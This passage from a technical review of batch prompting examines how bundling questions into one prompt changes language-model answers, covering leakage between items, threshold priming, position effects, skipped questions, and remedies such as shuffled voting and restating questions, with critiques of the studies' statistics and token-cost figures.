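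Some of the 1.4-point advantage could come from the choice of bundle size. The random scores are the same as those in the paper's main table, where Cheng and colleagues had picked the best of four bundle sizes for each dataset. They also did not test whether mistakes spread, which would have required replacing earlier answers with right or wrong ones and checking how the later answers changed.

Xie and Alanwar ran a similar experiment for harm and grading. They stopped a reply just before the model wrote its verdict on a chosen item, edited what came before, and read the probabilities for the next token. The item was in the middle or at the end of the bundle. This table shows averages over the five models.

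| What the researchers changed | Harm: decisions changed (%) | Grading: decisions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts, taken from another bundle | 16 | 14 |
| Companions' texts, taken from another bundle | 17 | 18 |
| Both | 12 | 13 |
| Earlier verdicts, taken from separate prompts | 8 | 6 |
| Earlier verdicts, shuffled | 13 | 12 |
| Earlier verdicts, all set to the lowest level | 48 | 39 |
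| Companions' texts, replaced by dashes | 24 | 17 |
| Texts replaced by dashes and verdicts set to the lowest level | 20 | 17 |

This is the best evidence that a model's own earlier answers affect its later ones, because the questions stay the same and only the answers change. The size of the effect is less certain, because verdicts from another bundle don't fit the texts they appear with, and this mismatch may itself change the model's decisions. Changing both texts and verdicts, which keeps them consistent, changed fewer decisions than changing either one alone. Verdicts from separate prompts also fit the texts, and they changed only 6% to 8% of decisions.

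The last three rows suggest that an earlier verdict matters mainly in combination with the text it belongs to, much as a worked example shows a new examiner how strict to be. Setting all the earlier verdicts to the lowest level changed almost half of the decisions on harm, but the same edit made little further difference once dashes had replaced the texts. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the edits may have changed different decisions at similar rates, but it supports the idea behind pattern induction better than the "nn yo" example does.

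The experiment does not show that mistakes spread in arithmetic or factual questions. A harsh grade for one student's answer sets a precedent for the next, but a wrong total for Ali's money has no bearing on a question about bolts of fibre. The edits also don't capture a simpler effect, in which long answers to early questions use up the space for later ones.

Researchers have also studied this effect in conversations, where, unlike in a bundled prompt, the model can't see later questions. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, gave four models up to five examples of one task and then a question from another. They supplied the correct answers to the examples, so the models' own mistakes could not affect later answers. GPT-4.1-mini did 15.7% worse on maths questions after three examples of judging film reviews than after three examples of maths questions.

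Switching from text tasks to picture tasks hurt performance much more than the reverse. After three examples, GPT-4.1-mini's performance fell 30% on average when it switched from text to pictures, and 3% in the other direction. Changing the answer format lowered this model's performance by a further 6 points but had no significant effect on the other three models. Whether the earlier task required reasoning made no significant difference.

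These figures probably overstate the harm of mixing tasks. Kawarada and colleagues compare each result with a conversation about the same task, where the earlier answers serve as good examples. Part of the loss therefore comes from not having those examples, and a comparison with separate prompts could give quite different results. Still, the examples had correct answers, so earlier answers can affect later ones even when they contain no errors.

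### The mix of questions and the model's threshold

People who judge documents' relevance to a search tend to be more generous after seeing several poor ones. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested language models for the same tendency, which they call *threshold priming*. They ran 20 trials on each of ten search topics. In every trial, a bundle began with documents that were either highly relevant (a correct score of 3) or irrelevant (0), followed in both cases by the same target documents, all with a correct score of 2.

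| Average score of the target documents | After 4 highly relevant | After 4 irrelevant | After 8 highly relevant | After 8 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama-2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a 0-to-3 scale when the opening documents were irrelevant. On the topic of how long a flea lives, they rose from 1.0 to 2.1 after eight opening documents. The targets and their positions were the same, so the difference must come from the opening documents.

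Llama-2 70B showed the effect with four opening and four target documents but not with eight of each, and most of the models showed little or no effect on one of the ten topics. The design can't separate the effect of the opening documents from the effect of the scores the model gave them, because both changed together.

Such a shift could matter, for example, in a systematic review, which collects all the research on a question. Reviewers first screen hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts for relevant studies. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini screen 6,642 studies from five software engineering reviews. They tested one study per prompt and bundles of 20, each with and without a sentence giving the true share of relevant studies. This table shows the range over the five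 reviews.

| Conditions compared | Llama 3.3 70B: decisions changed (%) | GPT-5-mini: decisions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, without and with the share | 0.9–2.3 | 0.5–6.3 |
| Bundles, without and with the share | 0 | 0.9–9.3 |
| Separate prompts and bundles, without the share | 5.6–26.7 | 1.3–14.0 |
| Separate prompts and bundles, with the share | 5.1–26.3 | 1.1–11.0 |

Bundling changed more decisions than the sentence did, and whether it led a model to include more or fewer studies depended on the review. The next table shows the change for each of the two models in percentage points, where a positive number means the model included more studies when they were bundled.

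| Relevant studies in the review | Average number per bundle of 20 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 0.6 | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | 0.7 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | 2.1 | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | 3.5 | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | 10.6 | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama became more lenient in the four reviews where most of the other items in the bundle were irrelevant, and much stricter in the one where about half were relevant. Threshold priming would predict this direction of change. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may move towards an intermediate inclusion rate within each bundle, but they call this a pattern, not an established mechanism.

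Their caution is justified, because the five reviews differ in subject and criteria as well as in their share of relevant studies, and only one is balanced. To isolate the effect of the mix, researchers would have to put the same study in some bundles with mostly relevant studies and in others with mostly irrelevant ones, as Chen, Liu and colleagues did. Bundling can also change how readily a model gives a positive answer, whatever the mix. When Xie and Alanwar bundled comments at random, Gemma 4 flagged 31% of them as harmful, compared with 49% in separate prompts, while GLM-4 flagged 48% both ways.

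Hida and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they did not directly measure how many decisions would change on repetition. GPT-5-mini's two bundled conditions give a rough idea. They used the same bundles and differed by only one sentence, yet up to 9.3% of decisions changed, so a good part of the bundling effect could be ordinary variation. For Llama, none of the 6,642 bundled decisions changed when the researchers added the sentence. This is surprising, because merely repeating a prompt changed at least a few decisions in all of Xie and Alanwar's tests. Hida and colleagues think that long prompts dilute the information, but it would be worth checking that the sentence was really in the prompts.

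The study also shows that an overall score can improve even when more decisions are wrong. In the review where 3.5% of studies were relevant, bundling raised Llama's F2, a score that gives extra weight to finding relevant studies, from 0.37 to 0.46. But it also changed 85 decisions from right to wrong and only 29 from wrong to right. Someone who mainly wants to avoid missing relevant studies might accept this, but they would have more irrelevant papers to read.

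### Answers under the wrong number

A model can judge every question correctly and still put the answer to question seven under number eight. Cheng and colleagues numbered their questions and answers partly to help the model match them, but they did not report a test without numbers. Xie and Alanwar count missing and invalid verdicts, which affected at most 13 of the 2,000 items in any condition. This count can't detect a verdict given under the wrong number, because such a verdict still looks valid.

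Such mistakes are especially hard to detect with yes/no questions. In a review where 2.9% of studies are relevant, two randomly chosen studies have the same correct label 94% of the time, so a model could swap their answers and usually still be right. In the balanced review, it would be right half the time. Misfiling would be easier to measure with questions that all have different answers, such as twenty sums with different totals. A wrong total that is the correct answer to another sum in the bundle is probably misfiled. Repeating the test with each sum in a separate prompt would show how often such matches occur by chance.

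Some evidence suggests that misfiling isn't the main cause of leakage. Xie and Alanwar first noticed the effect in a commercial system for moderating Chinese video comments, which judges each comment in a request against a shared context instead of writing one long list of verdicts. On two sets of comments, bundling 16 per request changed 9.2% and 10.7% of the system's decisions compared with separate requests, while repeating the same bundles changed only 1.7% and 1.5%. In a follow-up with fixed comments and chosen companions, the companions still affected the verdict even when the researchers quoted the comment again inside the question, which should have left little doubt about which one the model had to judge.

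## Position in the bundle, order and skipped questions

A model may do worse on a question near the end of a bundle than on the same question at the start, for three reasons. It may leave the question unanswered. It may have used so much of its output space on earlier questions that it has to cut its working short. Or it may have plenty of space left but make a mistake because the earlier questions and solutions distract it. Raising the output limit helps only when space is the problem. A program can detect a missing answer, but a wrong answer caused by distraction looks like any other answer.

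### Accuracy by position

Pan and colleagues measured how accurate their models were at each position in a bundle. Because they rotated the questions, differences in difficulty can't explain the results. The models were consistently more accurate on earlier questions, and accuracy on later ones tended to fall as bundles grew.

The overall scores give a rough idea of how large the gap between the first and later problems can be. DeepSeek-R1 solved 81.7% of the AIME24 competition problems when it got them separately and 66.7% when it got them in pairs. If pairing did not lower its accuracy on the first problem, it must have solved 51.7% of the second ones. In bundles of five, it solved 31.3% overall, so under the same assumption it would have solved 18.7% of the last four problems.

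The assumption can't be right for a weaker model. R1-7B solved 54.2% of the problems separately but only 5.75% in bundles of five. Even if all its correct answers were to the first problem in each bundle, it would have solved only 28.8% of those first problems. Bundling therefore lowered accuracy on the first problem too, which none of the three reasons explains. One likely cause is that a reasoning model often leaves its final answers until the end of the reply. If it gets stuck in a loop on the third problem, it may never report its answer to the first. Repetition and truncated output were common in Light-R1-7B, a further-trained version of the same model.

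Pan and colleagues attribute the decline at later positions to omission, output tokens used on earlier questions, and "noise" from earlier reasoning. Their error analysis supports the first cause, since omissions were one of R1's two main types of failure. They infer that R1 often concentrates on the first question, but omissions and reasoning errors together account for 42%, so omissions alone must account for less.

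The evidence for noise is weaker. In one reply, R1-7B had to count the triples of whole numbers that add up to 300 and meet a second condition, but it ended up working on an equation containing 2006, a number in neither question. The model had clearly lost track of the problem, but this doesn't show that the earlier question caused the error. A better test would be to replace the long solution to the first problem with a short, correct one. If the second answer then improved, the earlier reasoning must have interfered with it.

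### Output space

Pan and colleagues split replies to AIME24 bundles by hand into the part about each question and counted the tokens in each part to see how models divide their effort. R1 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, which do relatively well on bundles, used fewer tokens on the first question when others followed it. R1-7B devoted a large share of its reasoning to the first question, and the researchers conclude that this left too little space for the rest.

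This is plausible because Qwen3 8B used roughly 15,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, so a limit of 32,000 tokens has room for only two problems. But raising the limit hardly changed R1-7B's scores, so running out of space is not the main reason for its losses, even if it uses too many tokens on the first question.

A model might also keep its replies to a familiar length, whatever the limit, so that a long first solution leaves less room for reasoning on later questions. This is one of the untested explanations Srivastava and colleagues proposed for shorter reasoning in bundles. They also report that models use more tokens on the harder questions in a bundle and shorten their reasoning on the easier ones. This is sensible when a hard question needs the extra work, but a hard question at the start could leave especially little room for the others.

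### Easy or hard questions first

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of order by sorting the problems in each prompt from easy to hard or from hard to easy. The easy-first order consistently gave better overall accuracy. They explain that a hard problem at the start sets off long, redundant reasoning, while an easy one encourages a concise style that carries over to the others. They say the test used AIME24 and AIME25, but one panel of the results is labelled MATH500, so it isn't entirely clear which problems the result covers.

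The researchers sorted the problems by difficulty, measured by R1-7B's failure rate on each one. They don't explain the choice, but a failure rate gives every problem a score and reflects what is hard for a model, which may differ from what is hard for a person. Two of the tested models are further-trained versions of R1-7B, so they probably struggle with similar problems. For an unrelated model, the order could be partly wrong, which would make the benefit of putting easy problems first look smaller than it is.

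The result can occur even if hard problems cause no special harm. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time, and skips the second problem in half of its replies.

| Accuracy in this example (%) | First problem | Second problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem first | 90 | 15 | 52.5 |
| Hard problem first | 30 | 45 | 37.5 |

The easy-first order scores 15 points higher only because skipping an easy problem loses an answer that would probably have been correct. If the second problem instead lost a fixed 10 points, whatever its difficulty, both orders would average 55%. A test of whether hard problems do extra harm to the next problem would compare the same easy problem after a hard one and after another easy one.

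*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) found that newer models also tend to follow the order of the prompt when another order would score higher. Its questions carry different numbers of points, and in one condition the easiest are worth the most. The two strongest models, labelled DSV4-F and DSV4-P, did well when these questions came first. When the hard, low-value questions came first, the models still mostly solved them in the order given. The correlation between a question's place in the prompt and when the model solved it was about 0.6. Their scores, averaged over bundles of 5, 10 and 20 questions, fell by 16 to 19 points.

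The questions carry different values in these scores, and missing an easy one lowers the score more than missing a hard one, so accuracy may have fallen less than the score. Still, the evidence from both studies favours putting easy questions first, and doing so has no downside for a user who knows which ones are easy.

### Labelling short texts

For simple classification, Wang and colleagues found no such decline. They plotted how errors accumulate from the first position in a bundle to the last, for every model, benchmark and bundle size. If every position has the same error rate, the first half of the bundle should contain half of the errors, and most of the plots came close to this. The researchers describe exceptions, such as GPT-3.5 on bundles of 50 film reviews, as rare.

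This kind of plot can hide a moderate effect. If the error rate rises steadily from 20% at the first position to 30% at the last, the first half of the bundle contains 45% of the errors. The curve is then never more than 5 percentage points from the even line, which a reader could easily take for noise. Wang and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the labels on which errors fell, but judged the effect of position from the plots.

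Small bundles also provide little data on each position. With 100 prompts of five texts, each position has 100 answers, and at an error rate of 28% the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Larger bundles contain more answers and more errors, which smooths the curve and may be why the researchers saw errors spread more evenly as bundles grew. Their results make a collapse in accuracy towards the end of the bundle unlikely on these tasks, but do not rule out a decline of several points.

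Pan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the tasks, since a label requires much less work than a competition problem. This fits the first two reasons for late failure, because a model that writes one word per text uses little output space and has few opportunities to stop early. But a study of search results suggests that distraction can still affect short answers.

### Ninety passages in one prompt

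Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro score how well passages answer a search query, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (contains the exact answer). The passages came from a private collection of legal documents and two public collections. For each query, the researchers put either 30 or all 90 passages in a prompt and repeated the test in 15 random orders, so the same passage appeared in different positions.

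They then compared the average scores of relevant and irrelevant passages at each position. With 30 passages per prompt, the gap stayed fairly even across positions. With 90, it almost disappeared towards the end, so scores there were of little use for telling whether a passage was relevant. GPT-4o also had trouble with passages in the middle of the prompt, a pattern known from research on single questions about long texts.

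The loss also appears in the overall results. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three collections, with one score per passage. This area measures, from 0 to 100, how well the scores rank relevant passages above irrelevant ones.

| Area under the curve | One passage per prompt | 30, random order | 90, random order | 90, search engine's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
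| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 38.7 | 29.7 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 33.3 | 29.7 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Nova Pro | 34.0 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

GPT-4o and Nova Pro lost less than a point with bundles of 30, while all three models lost 8 to 10 points with bundles of 90. The longest prompts contained about 24,000 words, well within the models' context windows, and a score from 0 to 3 takes very little output, so a lack of context or output space is unlikely to explain the drop. The models gave scores for questions near the end of the prompt, but those scores contained little information. This is the best evidence that answers to late questions can get worse even when the model has room to give them.

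It is unclear why these models failed at 90 passages when others labelled 100 short texts with errors spread fairly evenly. The passages were much longer, at about 270 words each in the longest prompts, while many texts in the classification study were single sentences. Judging relevance also means comparing every passage with a query that may be thousands of words away. All three models are now old, so the point at which scores stop being useful has probably moved.

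When Korikov and colleagues kept the passages in the search engine's order and split the list into smaller bundles, the scores jumped where one bundle ended and the next began. Two neighbouring passages could therefore get different scores partly because one was last in its prompt and the other first. If a user splits a long list into bundles and then ranks all the items by score, these jumps would affect the ranking.

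### What shuffling can detect

Chen and colleagues tested prompts of up to 2,000 items. For each task and size, they shuffled one set of items twice and reran the tests. Success rates hardly changed at any size, and the researchers conclude that order has little effect on overall performance.

This doesn't mean that late items do as well as early ones. Suppose a prompt contains 100 equally easy reviews, and a model labels the first 90 perfectly but guesses the last ten. It makes five errors on average in any order, because shuffling changes only which reviews come last. If e_j is the chance of an error at position j, and errors are independent, the chance of getting every label right is

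$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-e_j).$$

This product is the same for every order of the items, about 0.1% in the example. The items in the study had all tested as easy on their own, so they resemble this example more than a mix of easy and hard problems, where order would matter.

The results for 90 passages are a real example. The last two columns of the table differ by at most 1.3 points, so replacing the search engine's order with a random one barely changed the overall score. Yet the models could hardly distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones near the end of the prompt.

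Shuffling can show whether some arrangements give a better total than others. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this, but they ran at most 128 combinations of model and task per size in each order, which may be too few to reveal a difference of a few points. To find out whether late items do worse, researchers have to score each item separately and compare the scores by position. The second version of the experiment, in which the models labelled each item, provides the data for that.

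### How often models skip questions

A skipped question leaves a visible gap in the reply. In one example from Pan and colleagues, R1-7B had to find the largest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. It found the number, 5,694, but got the last step wrong and answered 996 instead of 699. It then ended the reply without answering the second question. A model can also solve a question but leave it out of the final list. The user sees a missing answer in both cases, but the researchers count the second as an error in the summary.

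Chen and colleagues asked twelve open or inexpensive models to label every item in a prompt. In 171 of 4,620 replies (3.7%), the model labelled only the first items, almost always when the prompt had 500 items or more. About 1,260 replies were to prompts of that size, so up to 14% of those replies were incomplete in this way. The rate may have been higher among the replies that a program could read, since many others at these sizes were unreadable.

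GPT-5 Nano skipped items in 28 replies, and in up to 27% of its replies to the largest prompts, while Qwen3-Instruct and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never did. However, Qwen3-Instruct's complete lists often contained wrong labels.

Only 27 of the 171 incomplete replies suggested processing the items in smaller groups. GPT-5 Nano mentioned the difficulty in 19 of its 28 incomplete replies, DeepSeek V3 and the two gpt-oss models did so in fewer than a fifth of theirs, and the other models never did.

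Models seem to rarely skip questions with short answers in bundles of ordinary size. In Xie and Alanwar's bundles of 25, at most 0.65% of the verdicts were missing or invalid. The rate is probably higher for long answers, since R1 often skipped competition problems in bundles of five or fewer.

Numbering alone does not prevent omission. R1 skipped problems numbered "Q1", "Q2" and so on, despite an instruction to answer them one by one, and the incomplete lists of labels were numbered too. Wang and colleagues also stated the number of texts in their classification prompts, but they did this in every bundle, so we can't tell from their results whether it helped. Measuring the benefit of numbers, a stated count or a final checklist requires running the same bundles with and without each one.

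Such a test should count correct answers as well as missing ones. If a checklist makes a model guess on ten yes/no questions it would otherwise have skipped, about five of the guesses will be right, so accuracy rises even though the model has not worked on any of those questions. Comparing the accuracy of the newly filled answers with chance would show whether the model did more than guess.

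## Methods that recover lost accuracy

A model that answers a question wrong near the end of a bundle may answer it correctly near the start, so asking the same questions in several orders and taking a vote can correct some mistakes. Other methods change what the model writes before each answer. Both approaches leave the model unchanged, so a user can combine them with fine-tuning on bundled questions, training for brief reasoning, a better bundle size or an easy-first order. But both approaches use extra tokens or calls, which reduces the savings from bundling.

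### Voting over several orders

*BatchPrompt* (Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues, 2024) runs each bundle several times, shuffling the questions each time, and takes the most common answer to each question. It also has the model mark every answer "confident" or "not confident", and removes a question from the bundle early if the model gives the same answer two rounds in a row and marks it "confident" both times.

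```
for each bundle:
    active = all questions in the bundle
    for round = 1 to K:
        shuffle the active questions and send them in one prompt
        for each active question:
            count the model's answer as one vote
            if this answer matches the previous one
               and the model was confident both times:
                remove the question from active
    for each question: choose the answer with the most votes
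```

One of their examples comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The question is whether the Song of Songs is in the Old Testament, and the passage says that it is. The model saw this question in a bundle of 16, in five different orders:

| Round | Position in the bundle | Answer | Votes so far (yes–no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1–0 |
| 2 | 6 | Yes | 2–0 |
| 3 | 4 | No | 2–1 |
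| 4 | 12 | Yes | 3–1 |
| 5 | 8 | No | 3–2 |

The vote is correct after both three and five rounds, although the model answered incorrectly in two rounds. It answered correctly when the question was at position 12 and incorrectly when it was at position 4, so a late position can't be the only cause of errors. Each shuffle also changes which questions and answers come before this one. Early stopping would have removed the question after the second round if the model had been confident in both answers.

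Let p be the share of orders in which the model answers a given yes/no question correctly. If the orders are random, a majority of K rounds (with K odd) is correct with probability

$$\sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K}\binom{K}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{K-j}.$$

Voting across rounds with different orders helps only if the model gets a question right in most orders. If it is right in 80% of orders, three rounds raise the chance of a correct answer to 90% and five rounds raise it to 94%. If it is right in only 40% of orders, three rounds lower the chance to 35% and five rounds lower it to 32%. If a passage misleads the model in every order, every vote is wrong and voting can't correct the error.

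### Results of voting

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on BoolQ, QQP (judging whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates) and RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another). This table shows GPT-4's accuracy with and without early stopping.

| Accuracy of GPT-4 (%) | Separate | Bundle, one round | Five rounds, all questions | Five rounds, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
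| BoolQ, bundles of 32 | 90.6 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| BoolQ, bundles of 64 | 90.6 | 72.8 | 82.8 | 88.8 |
| QQP, bundles of 32 | 87.2 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
| QQP, bundles of 64 | 87.2 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| RTE, bundles of 32 | 91.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 91.1 |
| RTE, bundles of 64 | 91.5 | 80.7 | 87.7 | 84.8 |

The paper emphasises the bundles of 32, where voting with early stopping matches separate prompts on all three datasets with 15.7% of the calls. BoolQ and QQP had 320 questions each and RTE had 269, so the differences from separate prompts amount to one more correct answer on BoolQ, four more on QQP and one fewer on RTE. However, this match is weak evidence that voting recovers lost accuracy, because bundling had lost little accuracy in the first place.

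The bundles of 64 are a better test. On BoolQ, five rounds with early stopping recovered 16 of the 18 points lost to bundling. This beat keeping every question in the vote, perhaps because the hard questions that remain in later rounds share a prompt with fewer others. Lin and colleagues deliberately don't refill those bundles. On RTE, however, early stopping did worse than full voting. A question that gets the same wrong answer twice is removed with that answer. The confidence rating does little to prevent this, since the models called about 90% of their answers confident when all the worked examples carried that label.

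Voting helped GPT-3.5 less. In bundles of 32, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 86.8% to 70.0%, and five rounds of voting without early stopping raised it only to 77.2%. On RTE, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 71.8% and was still 71.8% after nine rounds, so most of its errors there evidently did not depend on the order of the tasks.

The largest sample is 1,280 problems from GSM8K. GPT-4 solved 94.9% of them in separate prompts, 89.1% in bundles of 32, and 92.0% in bundles with five rounds of voting. Voting recovered half of the lost accuracy, but the model had to write five solutions to each problem instead of one. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so voting probably cost more than separate prompts, and it was still less accurate.

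### What the votes cost

Lin and colleagues report that voting with early stopping used 27.4% as many input tokens as separate prompts on BoolQ, 18.6% on QQP and 30.8% on RTE. These figures are too low. No question can be dropped before the end of the second round, so the first two rounds on BoolQ must take at least 2 × 56,346 = 112,692 tokens, but the paper lists 105,419 for three rounds.

The paper seems to count the shared instruction and examples only in the first round. Its token counts for MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, fit this exactly. Going from one round to three adds 31,362 tokens at every bundle size, twice the length of the 320 items without the instruction. In practice, every prompt has to contain the instruction. If it is counted each time and each bundle still has at least one active question in every round, five rounds use 39% as many tokens as separate prompting on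 BoolQ, 31% on QQP and 44% on RTE.

These savings are still large, but the paper doesn't count output tokens. A model that votes five times on a question also writes five answers, each with a confidence rating.

The reported number of calls may be slightly too high, because the paper doesn't subtract calls that early stopping makes unnecessary. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, GPT-4 with bundles of 32 uses the same number of tokens after nine rounds as after three, so no questions can have been left after the third. But the listed number of calls still rises from 6 to 18.

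Without early stopping, the cost grows with every round. If the shared text has S tokens and a question has q, K rounds use fewer input tokens than separate prompts only if

$$K<\frac{S+q}{S/b+q}.$$

For bundles of 32, this limit is 6.8 rounds on BoolQ, 9.7 on QQP and 6.1 on RTE. Lin and colleagues say that bundling can use more tokens than separate prompting from nine rounds onwards, but by their own token counts for a single round, seven rounds already do on BoolQ and RTE. The limit is much lower when the shared text is short. With a 200-token instruction and 50-token questions, it is at most five rounds, however large the bundle.

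### Errors that remain after the vote

Shuffling a bundle changes the order of the questions but keeps the same questions together. If a bundle of poor student answers leads a model to score an average one higher, this may happen in every order. Xie and Alanwar show that voting across different orders averages out the effects of order and position, but not the main effect of the other questions in the bundle.

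Sending each question alongside different questions in every round also averages out that effect. Xie and Alanwar tried this on their harm and grading tasks, putting each item in 15 different bundles. The decision from a single bundle differed from the decision from a separate prompt for 16.0% of the items. Taking the majority decision across the 15 bundles lowered this to 12.6%, a reduction of only about a fifth for 15 times as much work.

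Bundled decisions that still differ from those made with separate prompts aren't necessarily wrong. After calibration, the decision from a separate prompt differed from the majority of thirteen bundles 10.4% of the time, and the decision from one further bundle differed 11.0% of the time, so the separate prompt was like one more context in which the model could judge the item. Voting makes such decisions more stable, but only a comparison with human labels can show whether it makes them more accurate.

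Research on single questions shows why it helps to vary the prompt between rounds. In *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), permuting the input raised voted accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 75.4% to 81.6%. The accuracy of a single reply hardly changed, but the same mistakes recurred less often, so the correct answer was more likely to win the vote. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that sending the same prompt 12 times gave highly correlated votes, and that using 12 different prompts gave more accurate and more stable verdicts.

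A model still makes many of the same errors when the prompt is varied. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) reports correlations of 0.34 and 0.39 between errors on two presentations of the same multiple-choice questions. If a model is wrong 20% of the time in both presentations, a correlation of 0.35 means that 48% of its errors in one recur in the other, compared with 20% if the errors were independent. The correlation between two orders of a bundle may be higher or lower, but if the model gets a few questions wrong in every order, voting can't correct them, however many rounds are run.

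### Restating each question

Feng, Hong and Zhang (2024), in *Auto-Demo Prompting*, tell the model to copy each question before answering it. In the notation used earlier, it then draws answer i from

$$P\big(A_i \mid I, Q_1,\dots,Q_b,\,(Q_1,A_1),\dots,(Q_{i-1},A_{i-1}),\,Q_i\big).$$

The pairs in brackets look like the worked examples in a few-shot prompt, and Feng and colleagues expect them to work the same way. By the tenth question, the model has nine such examples in its context, all of which it wrote itself. Some of the answers may be wrong, but the researchers cite earlier work in which wrong labels in worked examples lowered accuracy by at most 5%.

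In reported tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on five datasets, restating the questions gave better results than ordinary bundling in most experiments. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 95.7% with 16 problems per prompt and 95.3% with separate prompts.

That 0.4-point gap is too small to show that bundles of 16 beat separate prompts, though it is good evidence that they do not lose several points. Feng and colleagues don't state how many problems they used, but on the full test set of 1,319, the scores correspond to 1,262 and 1,257 correct answers. If the two scores came from independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference would be 0.4 ± 1.6 points. Comparing the same problems one by one could narrow the interval, but not by enough to establish a difference. Even if exactly five answers had changed, all from wrong to right, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance 6% of the time.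 With independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size would require about 42,000 problems per condition.

The researchers then grouped similar questions together, so that the model's own examples would be more relevant. GPT-4o scored 90.3% on RTE in bundles of 16, compared with 88.4% when it answered the questions separately, a difference of five answers on the 277 available items. On QQP, it scored 87.3% in bundles of 32, 2 points more than when it answered separately. Feng and colleagues describe a consistent improvement over random grouping, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found no benefit from grouping similar questions for Codex. The findings may differ because Codex did not restate its questions, but the new gains are also small.

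Restating each question before answering it could help even if the finished question-answer pairs do nothing as examples. It puts the question immediately before its answer, so the model doesn't have to find question 14 in a long prompt and is less likely to answer question 13 instead. No finished pair comes before the first question, so if restating improves the first answer as much as the later ones, the examples can't be the cause.

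Feng and colleagues call the extra token use slight, but restating moves the questions into the output, where tokens are expensive. Take the earlier example of a 200-token instruction, 50-token questions and output at eight times the price of input. A separate prompt costs as much as 290 input tokens per question and a bundle of ten 110. Restating adds 50 × 8 = 400, so the total is 510, and separate prompts are much cheaper. In general, restating costs more than bundling saves if

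$$p_{\text{out}}\,q>p_{\text{in}}\,S\left(1-\frac1b\right).$$

At this price ratio, the method saves money only if the shared text is more than eight times as long as a question. This can happen when questions are short and there are many worked examples, but it rarely will with long passages like those in BoolQ.

### Changing the instructions or the stages

Simpler changes to the prompt have had mixed results. Lin and colleagues found that the questions need to be numbered. When only a dividing line separated them, the model sometimes returned 15 answers to 16 questions. They therefore number every item and end the prompt with a reminder of how many answers to give.

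Chen and colleagues tried three changes to the instructions in their study of item order, where models had to name the most frequent label among 2,000 items. Reminding the model to consider every item made little difference. Suggesting that it count the labels in groups and add up the counts helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the most, but the effect varied with the order of the items. Letting the models write their own instructions lowered accuracy for all three models. The models gave only one overall answer, so these results don't show whether such instructions make individual labels more accurate.

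In cascaded batch prompting, a method from 2026, the model first reasons about the questions, and a second stage maps the reasoning to answer labels. This could help when a strict answer format interferes with reasoning. But if the second stage is a separate prompt, every bundle needs a second call, in which the model has to read all the reasoning again. A useful comparison would be a single prompt in which the model reasons briefly before each label, since that avoids the second call and the rereading.

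### Smaller bundles, reshuffled and averaged

Korikov and colleagues combined repeated scoring with smaller bundles. For each search query, they had 90 passages to score from 0 to 3. The most varied version of their method has four steps:

1. Shuffle all 90 passages.
2. Split them into three bundles of 30.
3. Ask the model to score every passage in each bundle.
4. Repeat this 15 times and average the 15 scores for each passage.

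Shuffling before the split puts each passage in a bundle with different passages every time. In another version, the researchers split the list once and shuffled only within each bundle, so the same passages stayed together. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three collections, for a single score per passage and for the average of 15 scores.

| One score → average of 15 | Calls per query for 15 scores | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3 | Nova Pro |
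|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage per prompt | 1,350 | 39.0 → 50.7 | 33.3 → 38.7 | 34.0 → 40.3 |
| All 90 together, shuffled | 15 | 29.7 → 50.7 | 23.7 → 42.7 | 26.0 → 41.3 |
| Bundles of 30, never shuffled | 45 | 38.0 → 52.7 | 29.3 → 39.3 | 35.7 → 46.7 |
| Bundles of 30, shuffled within each | 45 | 38.3 → 55.0 | 29.0 → 45.0 | 34.0 → 49.3 |
| Bundles of 30, shuffled before the split | 45 | 38.7 → 55.0 | 29.7 → 46.7 | 33.3 → 49.3 |

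This comparison is the best evidence that repeated bundles can beat separate prompts, because both methods got 15 scores per passage. Lin and colleagues had compared several rounds of bundles with a single round of separate prompts. In this comparison, the smaller bundles with shuffling beat separate prompts by 4 to 9 points for every model, with a thirtieth of the calls. In a ranking test on the legal documents, Korikov and colleagues found that scoring passages one by one with 15 repeats took 15.3 times as long as their bundled method.

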